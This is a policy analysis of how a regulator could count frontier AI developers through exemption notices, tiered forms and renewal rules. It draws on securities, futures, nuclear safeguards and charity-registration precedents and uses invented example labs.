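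These percentages don't measure lawbreaking, because a company may instead rely directly on Section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act, the statutory exemption for private sales, which requires no filing with the SEC. Such a company would usually still have to deal with state regulators, so Hanley and Yu looked for Californian notices in rounds where a Californian company sold shares to at least one Californian venture capital firm and filed no Form D. More than 54% of those rounds had no Californian notice either. Some of the companies may have qualified for an exemption that requires no notice, but Hanley and Yu think at least some probably relied on Regulation D without filing Form D. Yu told Croft in *The Case of the Missing Form D*, an article from her university's business school, that companies weigh the risk of detection against the benefit of keeping information private.

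The risk of enforcement was small. Hanley and Yu cite an SEC study that found 210 enforcement cases over unregistered offerings in 2014 and 2015, and count about 5,000 companies in their sample that did not file in those years. Even if all 210 cases had involved those companies, the chance of facing one would have been about 4%, and almost all the cases included more serious violations. Given the filing rule, it is more surprising that 42% of rounds had a Form D than that the rest did not. Some companies file because the law requires it, and others gain something the formula leaves out, such as a clean record when they go public. The software company Snowflake filed two Form Ds in May 2020, one 701 days and the other 964 days after the investment, and listed its shares that September.

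### What visibility costs

Changes in how public Form D was, and in what outsiders could do with it, give some evidence of the size of v. Until September 2008, companies filed the form on paper, and anyone wanting to read one had to visit the SEC's reading room in Washington or write in. Online filing became compulsory in March 2009. Hanley and Yu found that companies were less likely to file afterwards, even though filing had become easier. The decline was larger among early-stage companies and among those in biotechnology, pharmaceuticals and high technology, groups that Hanley and Yu expected to have more secrets to protect. The switch to online filing came during a financial crisis, so online access may not explain all of the decline.

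Patent lawsuits provide a cleaner test. Some firms buy patents to sue companies that have money, and a Form D shows them who has just raised some. Companies that filed were 0.8 percentage points more likely to face a patent suit within two years, in a sample where about 6% of companies faced one at all. Over several years, 33 American states passed laws against abusive patent claims. These laws reduced the risk of being noticed by such firms without changing the form or the penalty. Filing rose in those states after the laws passed, but only among high-technology companies, the usual targets of these suits.

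Visibility has more mundane drawbacks too. In 2007 the American Bar Association told the SEC that companies were being flooded with offers of loans and services soon after filing a Form D. It added that some venture capital funds had begun to require, in their investment terms, that companies get the fund's consent before filing. An AI lab may similarly need its investors' consent to file.

Companies with the least to keep secret, or the least chance of keeping it secret, were the most likely to file. A company was 5.8 percentage points more likely to file a Form D for a round if the media had covered its previous one, and 4.3 points less likely if it was at an early stage. Filing was also more common for larger rounds and those with more investors. The industry effects were small, at 2.7 points for biotechnology and pharmaceuticals and 1.7 for high technology, and somewhat fragile. In a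 simple comparison, companies that had filed at least once were younger and more likely to be in biotechnology or pharmaceuticals than those that had never filed. The opposite pattern appears only in Hanley and Yu's regressions on individual rounds.

If AI developers behaved similarly, an exemption register would be most complete for labs with well-publicised models and big investors, which officials could find without it, and least complete for labs that used their models in-house and avoided the press. DIGIT could lower v by keeping the notices confidential, which would probably matter most to labs that avoid publicity.

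### Commodity pools and exemptions that lapse

American futures regulation makes an exemption depend on filing. A commodity pool is a fund that trades futures and similar contracts with its investors' money. Its operator must normally register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), but Rule 4.13(a)(3) exempts operators whose pools do only a little of this trading. An operator claims the exemption by filing a notice and must reaffirm it within 60 days after the end of each calendar year. Haviland warns that an operator that misses the deadline loses the exemption.

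An operator that loses its exemption and has to register must report every quarter to the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, and pay $200 for each business day that a report is late. An exempt operator avoids this by reaffirming its exemption claim on the NFA's website.

An operator that has filed before is also almost certain to be detected if it doesn't renew. The NFA has last year's claim, so it needs no investigation to see which operators have not renewed. Renewing also reveals little new, because the operator is already visible. With p near 1 and almost no additional v, the filing rule predicts that nearly every active operator will renew unless it forgets.

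The prediction is much weaker for first-time filers. An operator that has never claimed the exemption is not on any list of past claimants, so the NFA has no more reason to notice that it hasn't filed than DIGIT has to notice that Wexcombe hasn't. Counting lapsed claims would not show how well the threat works, because an operator may let its claim lapse after closing the fund. Regulators would need an independent list of active pools to distinguish those operators from those that forgot or refused to renew.

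The CFTC's staff seem to consider the notice worth keeping even when they relax other rules. In December 2025 they temporarily excused another group of operators from registration, SEC-registered advisers whose pools sell only privately to investors with special qualifications, but still required them to file a notice. Similarly, advisers exempt from full SEC registration can lose their exemption if they do not update their Form ADV.

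In 2007 the association of state securities regulators asked the SEC to make filing Form D a condition of the exemption again, partly so that the data would cover the whole market instead of a self-selected group of volunteers. But a condition has little effect if companies can switch to an exemption without one. Section 4(a)(5) of the Securities Act does require a company to file Form D to qualify, and Anthony writes that companies almost never use that exemption. The filing condition is only part of the reason, since the section also caps sales at $5 million and does not override state law.

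Section 4(a)(2) shows the same problem on a larger scale. In 2013 the SEC barred companies from using the main Regulation D exemption if certain people connected with the sale had a record of misconduct. Since then, according to the legal blog Free Writings, many investment banks have encouraged clients to rely on Section 4(a)(2). SEC staff counted $378 billion raised under the most popular Regulation D rule in the year to June 2025. Free Writings considers the official figures too low because of the banks' advice.

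An AI developer could avoid filing even more easily. If the exemption for small frontier developers depended on a notice, a lab that didn't want to file could claim that its training run used just under 10^26 operations and that the law therefore didn't apply to it.

A milder condition might deter fewer companies from admitting that they are covered. California's securities law lets a company keep its exemption after missing the state notice. But the company must file, and pay the fee it would have owed without the exemption, within 15 business days of discovering the omission or of a demand from the regulator. DIGIT could likewise let a late lab keep its exemption but charge it a share of the office's running costs, if the legislature had authorised the charge. The lab would lose some of the exemption's value without taking on every duty of a large developer.

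### Why silence is hard to interpret

New York City has already tried an AI disclosure rule that depends on each company's judgement of whether it is covered. The city enacted Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in 2023 (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). The law applies to automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Employers' main duties, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, are to have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool.

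An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might use software that it believes falls outside the legal definition, or might be breaking the law. An applicant can't tell which from the website. The title of Wright, Muenster and colleagues' (2024) study of the law, *Null Compliance*, reflects this ambiguity.

City officials also had trouble when employers posted nothing. New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the city's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors judged the enforcement "ineffective" and the department's compliance reviews inaccurate. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled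 most to identify violations when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit.

According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, the auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one. More careful checking can evidently uncover many more potential violations, but proving one would presumably require evidence of how the employer used its software, which a website is unlikely to provide.

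An AI register based on self-assessment would leave officials with the same difficulty. Suppose DIGIT knows of 40 companies that train large models, and seven of them file exemption notices. If ten of the 40 are small frontier developers, then three of the 33 companies that did not file have broken the rule. If 25 are small frontier developers, then 18 of the 33 have. DIGIT could not tell from the notices which case was true, because it would receive seven in both.

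Sometimes an outside fact rules out the innocent explanations for a missing filing. In December 2024 the SEC (2024) announced charges against two private companies and an investment adviser for failing to file Form D on time. The fines ranged from $60,000 to $195,000, according to Mondaq's *SEC Brings Enforcement Actions for Failures to Timely File Form D*. *Enforcement* (2024), a post on a website for corporate lawyers, calls such failures an open secret that the agency had not previously made a priority. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Brings Charges for Failure to File Form D Notice* notes that all three had advertised their offerings publicly. They therefore could not have relied on Section 4(a)(2), which covers only private sales, and the SEC concluded that they must have used Regulation D. A company that neither advertised nor filed would have been much harder to charge.

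An AI regulator could look for similar facts, such as a lab's public claim about the size of its training run. It could also require answers from companies on both sides of the threshold. For example, every developer that used more than 10^25 operations might have to state whether it had passed 10^26 and, if so, whether its group revenue exceeded $500 million. The lab with 9.7 × 10^25 operations would then have to sign a statement that an official could check. A lab could still avoid filing by claiming to be below 10^25, but a frontier developer would have to understate its operations at least tenfold to do so. Brackenfield, at 5 × 10^24, would still have nothing to file. However, more companies would have to file, including some that the law doesn't otherwise regulate.

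### The small quantities protocol

International nuclear inspectors excused small holders of nuclear material from a report of this kind and later had to restore it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In 1974, the agency created a standard add-on to these agreements, the small quantities protocol, for states with little or no material. IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) explains that the protocol suspended most of the detailed procedures while a state remained eligible. An eligible state could not have nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor. According to the Arms Control Association, it also had to keep its total holdings within limits, such as 1 kilogram of special fissionable material, a category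 that includes plutonium.

The old text let states hold small amounts of nuclear material without reporting them, as UN News' *UN atomic watchdog strengthens safeguards against diversion of nuclear material* reported. The IAEA could not require these states to submit an initial report of their material, or verify one. It had to judge their compliance mainly from outside information, the Arms Control Association found. The exemption depended on how much material a state had, but it also suspended the report that would have shown the agency that amount. A state that had miscounted or lied would therefore have looked the same to the agency as one that qualified.

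The IAEA's board accepted in June 2005 that the protocol was a weakness in the system, and revised the standard text that September. Under the new text, even the smallest holders must give the agency an initial report of their nuclear material, and inspectors may visit to check it. A state that already has a nuclear facility, or has decided to build one, can no longer use the protocol. States must also tell the agency as soon as they decide to build or authorise a facility, much as an AI developer might have to file when it commits to a large training run. The revised protocol still suspends many procedures and lets states combine some of their import and export reports into a single annual report.

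The revision reached existing members slowly because each state had to accept it. The protocol was in force in 76 states when the board made the change, and by the end of June 2006 only seven states had accepted the new terms, according to the IAEA. New York's legislature could require an initial report from every small frontier developer at once, without their consent. But the IAEA knew which states had signed the old protocol and could write to each of them, while DIGIT has no such list of small developers.

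## What the form asks and how it can scale with size

American investment advisers once had an exemption with the same weakness as the old nuclear protocol. Until 2011, an adviser did not have to register with the SEC if it had fewer than 15 clients over the past year, did not present itself to the public as an adviser and did not advise a regulated fund. Each private fund, such as a hedge fund or private equity fund, usually counted as one client, so an adviser could run 14 funds of any size without registering. The SEC (2011) noted in the rules that replaced this exemption that advisers using it did not have to report or keep records, and that its staff could not examine them. Neither an exempt adviser with 14 funds nor one illegally running 20 without registering would have appeared in the SEC's files.

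In the Dodd-Frank Act, its 2010 overhaul of financial regulation, Congress replaced the exemption with narrower ones. An adviser that works only for venture capital funds, which mostly buy shares in young private companies, is exempt whatever its size. An adviser that works only for private funds is exempt if it manages less than $150 million in the United States. Congress told the SEC to require reports from both groups, so the SEC calls them exempt reporting advisers. Every year since 2012, they have filed part of Form ADV, the ordinary registration form.

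Some exempt advisers still file nothing. A separate exemption with no reporting duty is available to a foreign adviser that has no office in the United States, has fewer than 15 American clients and investors, and manages less than $25 million of their money. The exemptions are also optional, and an adviser that qualifies for one may be able to register instead, so there can be fewer exempt filers than advisers eligible for exemption.

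### The seven items on the short form

Form ADV has one part mainly for the SEC's staff and another that is a brochure for clients. An exempt adviser skips the brochure and completes seven items of the staff part. The SEC's *Supporting Statement Revisions to Form ADV*, which the agency wrote in 2011 to justify the paperwork, lists those items.

| Item | What the adviser reports | How it helps the regulator |
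|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name and other identifying details | Tells advisers apart and shows where to reach them |
| 2.B | The exemption it relies on | Separates venture capital advisers from small private fund advisers |
| 3 | Its legal form, such as a partnership or a corporation | Shows what kind of legal entity is filing |
| 6 | Its other lines of business | Shows whether advising is a sideline |
| 7 | Related financial firms and details of each private fund | Connects related filers and gives an idea of size |
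| 10 | The people or companies that control it | Reveals filers with the same owner |
| 11 | Its disciplinary history | Helps staff decide whom to examine first |

Item 2.B records which exemption an adviser claims, but this is only the adviser's own conclusion about its status. The venture capital exemption has no size limit, so a total that mixed venture capital advisers with the other exempt advisers could include some very large firms among the small ones.

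The SEC can test that conclusion using Item 7, where the adviser must state the gross assets of each fund. Suppose an American adviser claims the $150 million exemption and lists funds of $40 million, $55 million and $70 million. They add up to $165 million, so an official has a reason to write to the adviser. The adviser must also name each fund's service providers, whose records could help confirm its answers.

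The short form leaves out Item 5, which asks registered advisers about their employees, clients and advisory work. As a result, *Investment Adviser Industry Snapshot 2025* (Investment Adviser Association and COMPLY, 2025), an annual compilation of Form ADV data by a trade group and a compliance company, has no employee numbers for exempt advisers. A regulator that later wanted to know how many people worked at exempt firms would have to go back and ask them all.

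### What the short form costs in time

The SEC estimated that an exempt adviser would need about 2 hours for the short form, plus an hour for each private fund. A registered adviser would need 40.74 hours in its first year, plus the same hour per fund. The ratio between the two totals shrinks as the number of funds grows.

| Private funds advised | Exempt adviser, first year | Registered adviser, first year |
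|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 hours | 41.74 hours |
| 6 | 8 hours | 46.74 hours |
| 14 | 16 hours | 54.74 hours |

Exempt status removes most of the form's fixed work, and the rest grows with the number of funds. The SEC expected exempt advisers to have six funds on average, so it attributed three-quarters of their first-year work to describing funds. An exempt adviser with 14 funds spends five times as long on the form as one with a single fund.

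Later filings take less time because the system fills in the previous year's answers. The SEC estimated that the annual update takes an exempt adviser 1 hour and a registered adviser 6. With the first filing spread over three years, it estimated an average yearly cost of $956 for exempt advisers and $6,229 for registered ones, excluding fees for outside lawyers and consultants.

These were forecasts, and the few commenters who addressed their accuracy thought them too low, though none supplied data. The SEC also assumed that advisers already knew their legal status and had most of the information they needed. An AI developer might spend two weeks adding up the computing operations of several teams and the revenue of its affiliates, then complete the form in twenty minutes. Much of that work comes from the law's definitions, so a shorter form would not remove it.

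A regulator can excuse many more firms from filing if it wants totals, such as total assets, than if it wants a count of firms. Larger registered advisers to private funds also file a more detailed report, Form PF, which exempt advisers do not have to file, according to the SEC's *Private Fund Statistics*. Regulators have proposed raising the form's filing threshold from $150 million in private fund assets to $1 billion. They estimate that almost half of current filers would no longer have to file it, but that it would still cover the vast majority of assets, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Form PF Amendments Signal Slimmer Private Fund Reporting*. The firms that stopped filing Form PF would still report some fund information on Form ADV.

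New York could divide its questions similarly. If a few companies like Halvorsen use most of the computing power, DIGIT could ask only them for detailed figures and cover most of the total. It would still need a short notice from every company like Wexcombe to count the frontier developers.

### Moving from exempt to registered

Exempt and registered advisers use the same online filing system. An exempt adviser that needs to register amends its existing Form ADV. It ticks a box to show it is applying for registration, completes the items it previously skipped and updates the answers already on file.

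This saves the adviser some typing and keeps the count accurate. Suppose New York has exemption notices from ten small frontier developers, including Wexcombe, and registrations from six large ones. Wexcombe's revenue passes $500 million, and it becomes a large developer the following January. The correct totals are now nine small developers and seven large ones, or 16 altogether. If the two lists were in separate systems and nobody cancelled Wexcombe's old notice, the state would count ten small developers and seven large ones, or 17.

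With a single record, an official could also see that the seventh large developer was not a new company and look back at its earlier reports of revenue and computing power.

Advisers also leave SEC registration, and generally must do so if their assets fall below $90 million. Those that stay in business may register with a state or, if they work only for private funds, become exempt reporting advisers. The Investment Adviser Association and COMPLY counted 847 advisers that ended their SEC registrations in 2024. A regulator that kept no record of exempt advisers might mistake some of those departures for closures.

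### Forecasts and filings

Before the reporting duty began, the SEC expected about 2,000 exempt advisers to file. According to COMPLY's *The Overlooked Growth of SEC-Registered Exempt Reporting Advisers* (2017), there were 2,124 by July 2012, about 6% more than the forecast.

The forecast and the filings could have matched this closely even if many exempt advisers never filed. The SEC had no specific data on how many advisers would qualify, so its staff worked from a venture capital yearbook, commercial databases, a hedge fund association's information and Form D filings. Many companies skip Form D, as Hanley and Yu found, and an obscure adviser could easily be missing from the other sources too. Such an adviser might also not have known about the new filing duty. If 3,000 advisers should have filed and the same 900 or so were missing from both the forecast and the filings, the two figures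 would still have agreed closely.

The count has since tripled.

| Date | Exempt advisers filing with the SEC | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 forecast | About 2,000 | SEC |
| July 2012 | 2,124 | COMPLY |
| July 2017 | 3,464 | COMPLY |
| 2023 | 5,762 | The Wealth Advisor |
| 31 December 2025 | 6,389 | PolicyRisk |

The 2023 figure comes from The Wealth Advisor's *SEC Releases Annual Report RIA Sector*, which reports SEC staff statistics. PolicyRisk's *SEC Seeks to Extend Form ADV for Adviser Registrations Smoothly* gives the latest figure in its summary of an SEC notice.

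COMPLY suggests that growth in exempt filers can partly stand in for growth in the number of new private fund advisers. That works only if coverage, the share of exempt advisers who file, stays roughly constant. If 90% filed in both 2012 and 2017, the true number of exempt advisers rose from 2,360 to about 3,850. But the SEC would have received the same number of forms in each year if there had been 3,500 exempt advisers throughout and coverage had risen from 61% to 99%.

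A rise in the share of exempt advisers who file is unlikely to explain all the growth in filings up to 2025. If the true number of exempt advisers had stayed the same while filings tripled, at most a third of them could have filed in 2012. The industry was also expanding, with the number of SEC-registered advisers growing from 12,578 in 2017 to 15,870 in 2024. The filings are fair evidence that the number of exempt advisers has risen, but they do not show how many never filed.

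The SEC's *Investment Adviser Statistics* (2024) relies on the registration status and exemptions that advisers report on their forms, so it can't count an adviser that never filed. Enforcement cases would not show how many such advisers there are, because they would include only the non-filers that the SEC had found and decided to pursue. To measure what share of advisers file when they should, regulators would need a list of advisers from a source other than the filings.

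### Federal and state filers

The figures above exclude exempt advisers that file with the states. There were 4,437 state-filing exempt advisers in 2024 and 4,764 in 2025, according to the Investment Adviser Association and COMPLY and ThinkAdvisor's *Number of RIAs Sets New Record* (2026).

The states supervise most smaller advisers. The Dodd-Frank Act generally moved advisers managing between $25 million and $100 million from the SEC to the states, according to the SEC's *Rules Implementing Amendments to the Investment Advisers Act of 1940*. Many states exempt some private fund advisers from state registration under a version of a model rule from the association of state securities regulators. Strictly Business Law Blog's *Guide to State Investment Adviser Registration Exemptions for Private Fund Advisers* says that, under the model rule, these advisers make the same Form ADV filings as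 an SEC exempt reporting adviser and pay the state a fee.

The latest federal and state figures add up to 11,153, but the number of exempt firms may be different. An adviser that is exempt with the SEC may also have to file with a state, and it can meet both requirements with one form, so it might appear in both counts. Some states also have no exempt reporting status. If one of them adopted it, the state total could rise even if no new advisers opened.

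Officials may not be able to remove the duplicates themselves. The SEC's *Form ADV Data* page says the agency has no access to data on state-registered advisers, which FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, maintains.

State AI registers could have the same problem. If ten small frontier developers each filed notices in California, New York and Illinois, a newspaper that added up the states' totals would report 30 companies instead of ten. The states could prevent this by using one form and giving each developer a single identification number that all three recognised.

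### An AI form with three tiers

A form for AI developers could follow Form ADV's structure, with a few questions for everyone and more for companies with heavier duties. The lowest tier would cover developers whose largest training run used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Tarnbrook, an invented lab whose largest run used 9.7 × 10^25, would be in this tier. Wexcombe would be in the middle tier, for small frontier developers, and Halvorsen in the top tier, for large ones.

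| Field | Tarnbrook | Wexcombe | Halvorsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Legal name, trading names and filer number | The same | The same, plus office addresses |
| Affiliates | Not asked | Controlling company and range of group revenue | The same, plus the owners New York already requires |
| Exemption claimed | Below the frontier threshold | Small revenue, or academic research | None |
| Largest training run | Range of operations | Range of operations | Range of operations |
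| Compute supplier | Only if the run exceeded 5 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Contact | One | One that can receive urgent warnings | Three, as New York already requires |

A name is enough for a crude count, but companies change names and sell products under different ones. A permanent filer number would prevent a renamed lab from appearing as a new one. Listing trading names would help officials match a product, such as a model called Merlin, to the registered company that made it.

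The office can use the affiliates field to check Wexcombe's claim that its group revenue is no more than $500 million, and to see when two labs on the register belong to the same group. The office would have to decide whether to publish the number of companies, the number of groups or both. If a holding company controls three frontier labs, for example, it would be accurate to report either three developers or one group.

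The form also needs a rule to avoid counting joint training runs twice. The SEC found that its data overstated the average number of funds per adviser because related advisers had reported the same fund several times. Its revised form lets an adviser leave out the details of a fund that another adviser is reporting. Similarly, if Wexcombe and Tarnbrook trained a model together, both could file, but only Wexcombe would describe the run. Tarnbrook would enter Wexcombe's filer number instead, so the register would show two developers and one run.

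The exemption field would work like Item 2.B and let the office count developers by the ground they claim. Without it, the office could not tell a university with a large research model from a start-up with no sales. A filer claiming more than one ground should choose a main one, or the subtotals will add up to more than the number of filers.

The training-run field should cover runs that a developer has finished, started or committed to, so that a lab partway through its first frontier run is not left out. Asking for only the largest run keeps the form short. If each run took as long to describe as the SEC allowed for a private fund, a lab with a dozen runs would spend another 12 hours on the form, and the office would still count it as one developer.

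Ranges are easier to fill in and reveal less than exact figures, but they hide changes within each range. If a range ran from 1.1 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 operations, a lab could more than double its largest run, from 1.2 × 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^26, and still tick the same box. Form ADV let advisers tick ranges for some questions about employees until the SEC replaced the boxes with numbers in 2011. An AI regulator could start with ranges and ask for figures later if it needed them to review the thresholds.

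If one range ended at exactly 10^26 and the next began there, a modest error in estimating how busy the chips were could put Tarnbrook in the wrong range. The form could instead have a range from 9 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 and ask anyone in it to attach a one-page calculation. Tarnbrook would still have to say whether it was a frontier developer, but an official would know to check its arithmetic.

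The compute supplier is the company whose data centre the developer used, or the developer itself if it owns the chips. This field can help the office find developers that have not filed. If four developers name the same cloud company, and that company tells the office it has six customers training at that scale, two may have failed to file. The supplier's records could also help confirm the size of a run, much as a fund's service providers can help confirm what an adviser reports.

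For the contact, a shared mailbox would be more reliable than one employee's address, because the employee may leave before the next filing.

For the smallest filers, the form can first drop the affiliate and revenue fields, since the revenue test does not apply to them. It can then drop the supplier field for labs well below the threshold. A lab whose largest run used 2 × 10^25 operations would then give only its identity, its exemption, a range and a contact. Even the shortest form should keep the range, because without it the office could not distinguish that lab from Tarnbrook, which might turn out to be a frontier developer if it made a single calculation error.

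### Companies just below a threshold

Tiers give companies a reason to stay or look small. Suppose a frontier developer expects $495 million in revenue this year, and in December a customer offers to pay $12 million for immediate delivery. If the company makes the sale, its revenue reaches $507 million and it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January. If it waits until January, it remains small for all of the next year. If a large developer's duties cost $2 million a year, as assumed for Wexcombe earlier, the company would gain by waiting unless the delay cost more than that.

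A lab can also stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations instead of continuing to 1.1 × 10^26. The register would be correct, since the lab would not be a frontier developer. But if several labs stopped just below the threshold, a reviewer might see the number of frontier developers fall and wrongly conclude that interest in large models had declined.

A regulator can look for avoidance or false reporting by comparing the number of labs just above the threshold with the number just below it. If labs ignored the threshold, the two numbers should be similar, provided that the ranges compared are narrow. A pile-up below the threshold would suggest avoidance, false reporting or both. AI registers may be too small for this to work well. If ten labs are close to the threshold and each is equally likely to fall on either side, seven or more will be below it about 17% of the time by chance, so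 a split of seven below and three above would be weak evidence.

A company whose revenue hovers around $500 million would also keep changing tiers. If its revenue were $510 million, $490 million, $505 million and $495 million in successive years, it would be classed as large, small, large and small in the years following each. Investment advisers have a buffer against this, because they generally must register with the SEC at $100 million in assets but need not leave until they fall below $90 million. If an AI law let large developers leave the top tier only when their revenue fell below $450 million, the company would stay large throughout. The buffer would make the yearly counts steadier, but it would also give companies a stronger reason to stay below $500 million, since the top tier would be harder to leave.

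Some companies may claim an exemption that they don't qualify for, by mistake or on purpose. The SEC faced this risk when it defined a venture capital fund. Among other conditions, the fund may put no more than 20% of its investors' commitments into investments outside the definition, must limit its borrowing, and must tell investors that it pursues a venture capital strategy. Several commenters warned that so many conditions would lead to accidental violations. Others worried that a looser definition would let private equity advisers stay unregistered. The SEC compromised with the 20% allowance, which lets a fund with $100 million in commitments put up to $20 million into investments such as ordinary loans or shares in listed companies.

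The SEC also considered limiting the exemption to funds that invest in small companies, but found no consensus on what "small" meant. It worried that a single measure, such as income or number of employees, would not suit some industries. Frontier AI laws use single measures of computing power and revenue, which makes a claim easier to check. The office can compare a claim of low revenue with the group's published accounts, or ask a private group for an extract from its accounts. With ten or twenty notices a year, it could check every one rather than a sample.

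False revenue claims can put developers in the wrong size tier without changing the total, while understating computing power can leave them out of the count. Suppose the register has ten small frontier developers and six large ones, but two of the ten belong to groups with billions in sales. There should be eight in each tier, and the total is still 16. If two other labs claim to have used 9.5 × 10^25 operations but used 1.5 × 10^26, they are missing from both tiers and the true total is 18. An office that wants to count frontier developers should therefore start by checking the labs that claim to have used just under 10^26 operations.

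## How renewal and removal keep the count current

An accurate notice can go out of date soon after a company files it. Wexcombe might close, merge with a rival or pass $500 million in revenue six months after filing, and its managers would have more urgent work than notifying DIGIT. If the law requires only one notice, the old entry stays on the register until an official happens to hear of the change. Regulators can prevent this by requiring companies to renew their notices and removing companies that don't. The accuracy of the count depends on how often companies must renew and how long the regulator waits before removing those that fail to.

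### How fast a register goes out of date

Suppose that 15% of the companies on a register disappear each year without telling anyone. Of 100 companies that filed on the same day, 85 are left after one year, 72 after two and 52 after four. The share of those entries that are out of date just before the next renewal is

1 − 0.85^T

where T is the number of years between renewals. That comes to 15% with yearly renewal, 28% with two-yearly renewal and 48% with four-yearly renewal.

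New companies also join the register between renewals, so the share of the whole list that is outdated is somewhat lower. Suppose there are always 100 active companies, because each year 15 close and 15 others open and file immediately. Between renewals, the register gains 15 names a year and loses none.

| Time since the last renewal | Original entries now out of date | Names on the register | Active companies |
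|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15% | 115 | 100 |
| 2 years | 28% | 130 | 100 |
| 4 years | 48% | 160 | 100 |
| 10 years, if the law never requires renewal | 80% | 250 | 100 |

The 15% is only an illustration, and AI companies may close or merge faster or slower than that. But whatever the rate, a register without removals never gets shorter. If the industry shrank from 100 companies to 60, the register would still grow as long as a few new companies filed each year, and an official using it to track growth would see an increase every year.

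The average overcount is easy to work out:

outdated entries = closures per year × average time a closed company stays listed

If all companies renew on the same date every two years, a company that closes stays listed for up to two years, or one year on average. With 15 closures a year, the number of outdated entries rises from none just after one deadline to 30 just before the next, averaging about 15. If each company instead renewed every two years from the date of its own first notice, the number would stay near 15. A common date is better for counting because the regulator can publish a total with no outdated entries just after the deadline.

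New companies cause the opposite error, an undercount, if they don't have to file until the next common filing date. The number missing is the number of new companies per year multiplied by their average wait in years. If 20 companies open each year and first file at the next annual deadline, they wait six months on average, so about ten are missing at a typical moment. If they must file within 30 days of starting a frontier training run, only one or two are missing (20 × 30/365 = 1.6).

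These two errors can nearly cancel in the total, as they did in the register of nine names described earlier. Suppose a register correctly lists all 100 companies on deadline day. Over the next year, 15 of them close and 20 others open, but nobody has to file until the next deadline. The register still lists 100 companies when there are 105, an error of about 5%, even though 15 of its entries are out of date and 20 active companies are missing. It therefore makes sense to tie a company's first notice to an event and its renewals to the calendar.

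### The first removal of small charities

American tax law offers a large test of what happens when a regulator introduces renewals after decades without them. Until 2007, a charity or club with revenue of $25,000 or less did not have to report to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) after obtaining tax-exempt status. *IRS Exempt Status Initiative* (Grønbjerg, McGiverin-Bohan and colleagues, 2011) describes how the Pension Protection Act of 2006 changed this. Almost every small exempt organisation now had to send a short electronic notice each year (Form 990-N, or the e-Postcard), although churches still did not have to file. An organisation that sent nothing for three years in a row would automatically lose its exemption.

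The first three years ran out on 17 May 2010. By then the IRS (2011) had been publicising the new duty for several years, and it mailed more than a million notices to organisations that had not filed. Even so, 292,643 small organisations had still not filed by the end of June 2010, equal to 41% of the small organisations in the agency's master file, according to a National Center for Charitable Statistics count cited by Grønbjerg and colleagues. The IRS then published the names of those at risk and gave the small ones until October. About 50,000 filed in the extra months, so at least 17% of the small organisations that had missed the first deadline were still active.

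In June 2011 the IRS announced that about 275,000 organisations had lost their exempt status. The agency believed the vast majority were defunct. The total included some larger organisations that had failed to file longer forms.

Many of the entries were very old. Grønbjerg and colleagues could find the last year on a published IRS list for 5,644 of the 6,152 Indiana organisations that lost their status. Of these, about 6% had last appeared in 1989, and almost a quarter before 2001. The IRS had apparently dropped such organisations from its published list when they didn't answer its occasional letters. But it kept them in its internal records because, until the 2006 act, it could not legally end an exemption just because an organisation didn't respond.

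As a result, the number of organisations removed was a poor guide to how inflated the published count had been. Press reports said the IRS had ended the exemptions of about 17% of the country's nonprofits. But in Indiana, only 55% of the organisations that lost their status were on the list published in April 2010. Grønbjerg and colleagues calculated that the published list shrank by 9%, but would have shrunk by about 16% if it had still included all the organisations that lost their status.

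The first removal also makes a register hard to use for trends. Indiana's count of nonprofits fell suddenly between 2010 and 2011, though some of the organisations removed had probably closed in the 1990s. An AI regulator that began with one-time notices and added renewal five years later would produce a similar false drop. It could reduce the distortion by recording when each company was last known to be active and recalculating the earlier totals.

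### How many of the removed charities still existed

An organisation may miss a renewal because it has closed or because its treasurer never heard of the form, and an official can't tell which from the missing form alone. Suppose a register lists 80 active organisations and 20 closed ones, and 90% of the active ones renew. The official receives 72 renewals. If she keeps all 100 names, she overcounts active organisations by 20, and if she deletes the 28 that didn't renew, she undercounts them by eight.

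A project by Grønbjerg and colleagues had surveyed Indiana nonprofits since 2002, and 108 of the participating organisations were on the IRS's at-risk list in 2010. The researchers tried to warn them before the October deadline. They reached 30% directly and another 28% indirectly, but could not reach 23%, even though they had tried to keep in touch over the years. Most of the rest had already filed or were known to have closed.

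Of the 108 organisations, 41 kept their exemption and 67 lost it. Of those 67, about 18 were defunct and at least 29 (43%) still existed at the end of 2010. The other 20 or so could have been either. These figures are hard to reconcile with the IRS's belief that the vast majority of organisations that lost their status were defunct.

The group was far from typical, however, because every organisation in it had been active enough to answer a survey in 2002 or later, while many of the others on the IRS's list had probably closed long before that. As a rough correction, suppose that the 45% of Indiana's removed organisations that had already dropped off the published list were all defunct, and that 43% of the rest still existed. The IRS would then be right that most of the removed organisations were defunct, but about 24% (0.55 × 0.43) would still have existed.

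The IRS could have estimated the share of organisations it had not heard from that were still active by tracing a random sample of them. A sample of 400 would have given an estimate accurate to within about five percentage points. Tracing 400 small clubs takes work, but much less than mailing a million letters.

Removal also burdens active organisations. One that wanted its exemption back had to apply and pay a fee, even if it had not needed to apply originally. For certain small organisations, the IRS cut the fee from the usual $400 or $850 to $100 and let them regain their status from the date they lost it. Grønbjerg and colleagues point out that an organisation that did not apply could disband, start filing corporate tax returns, or keep operating without the agency's knowledge. If many choose the last option, removal leaves the regulator knowing less about active organisations than it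 did before.

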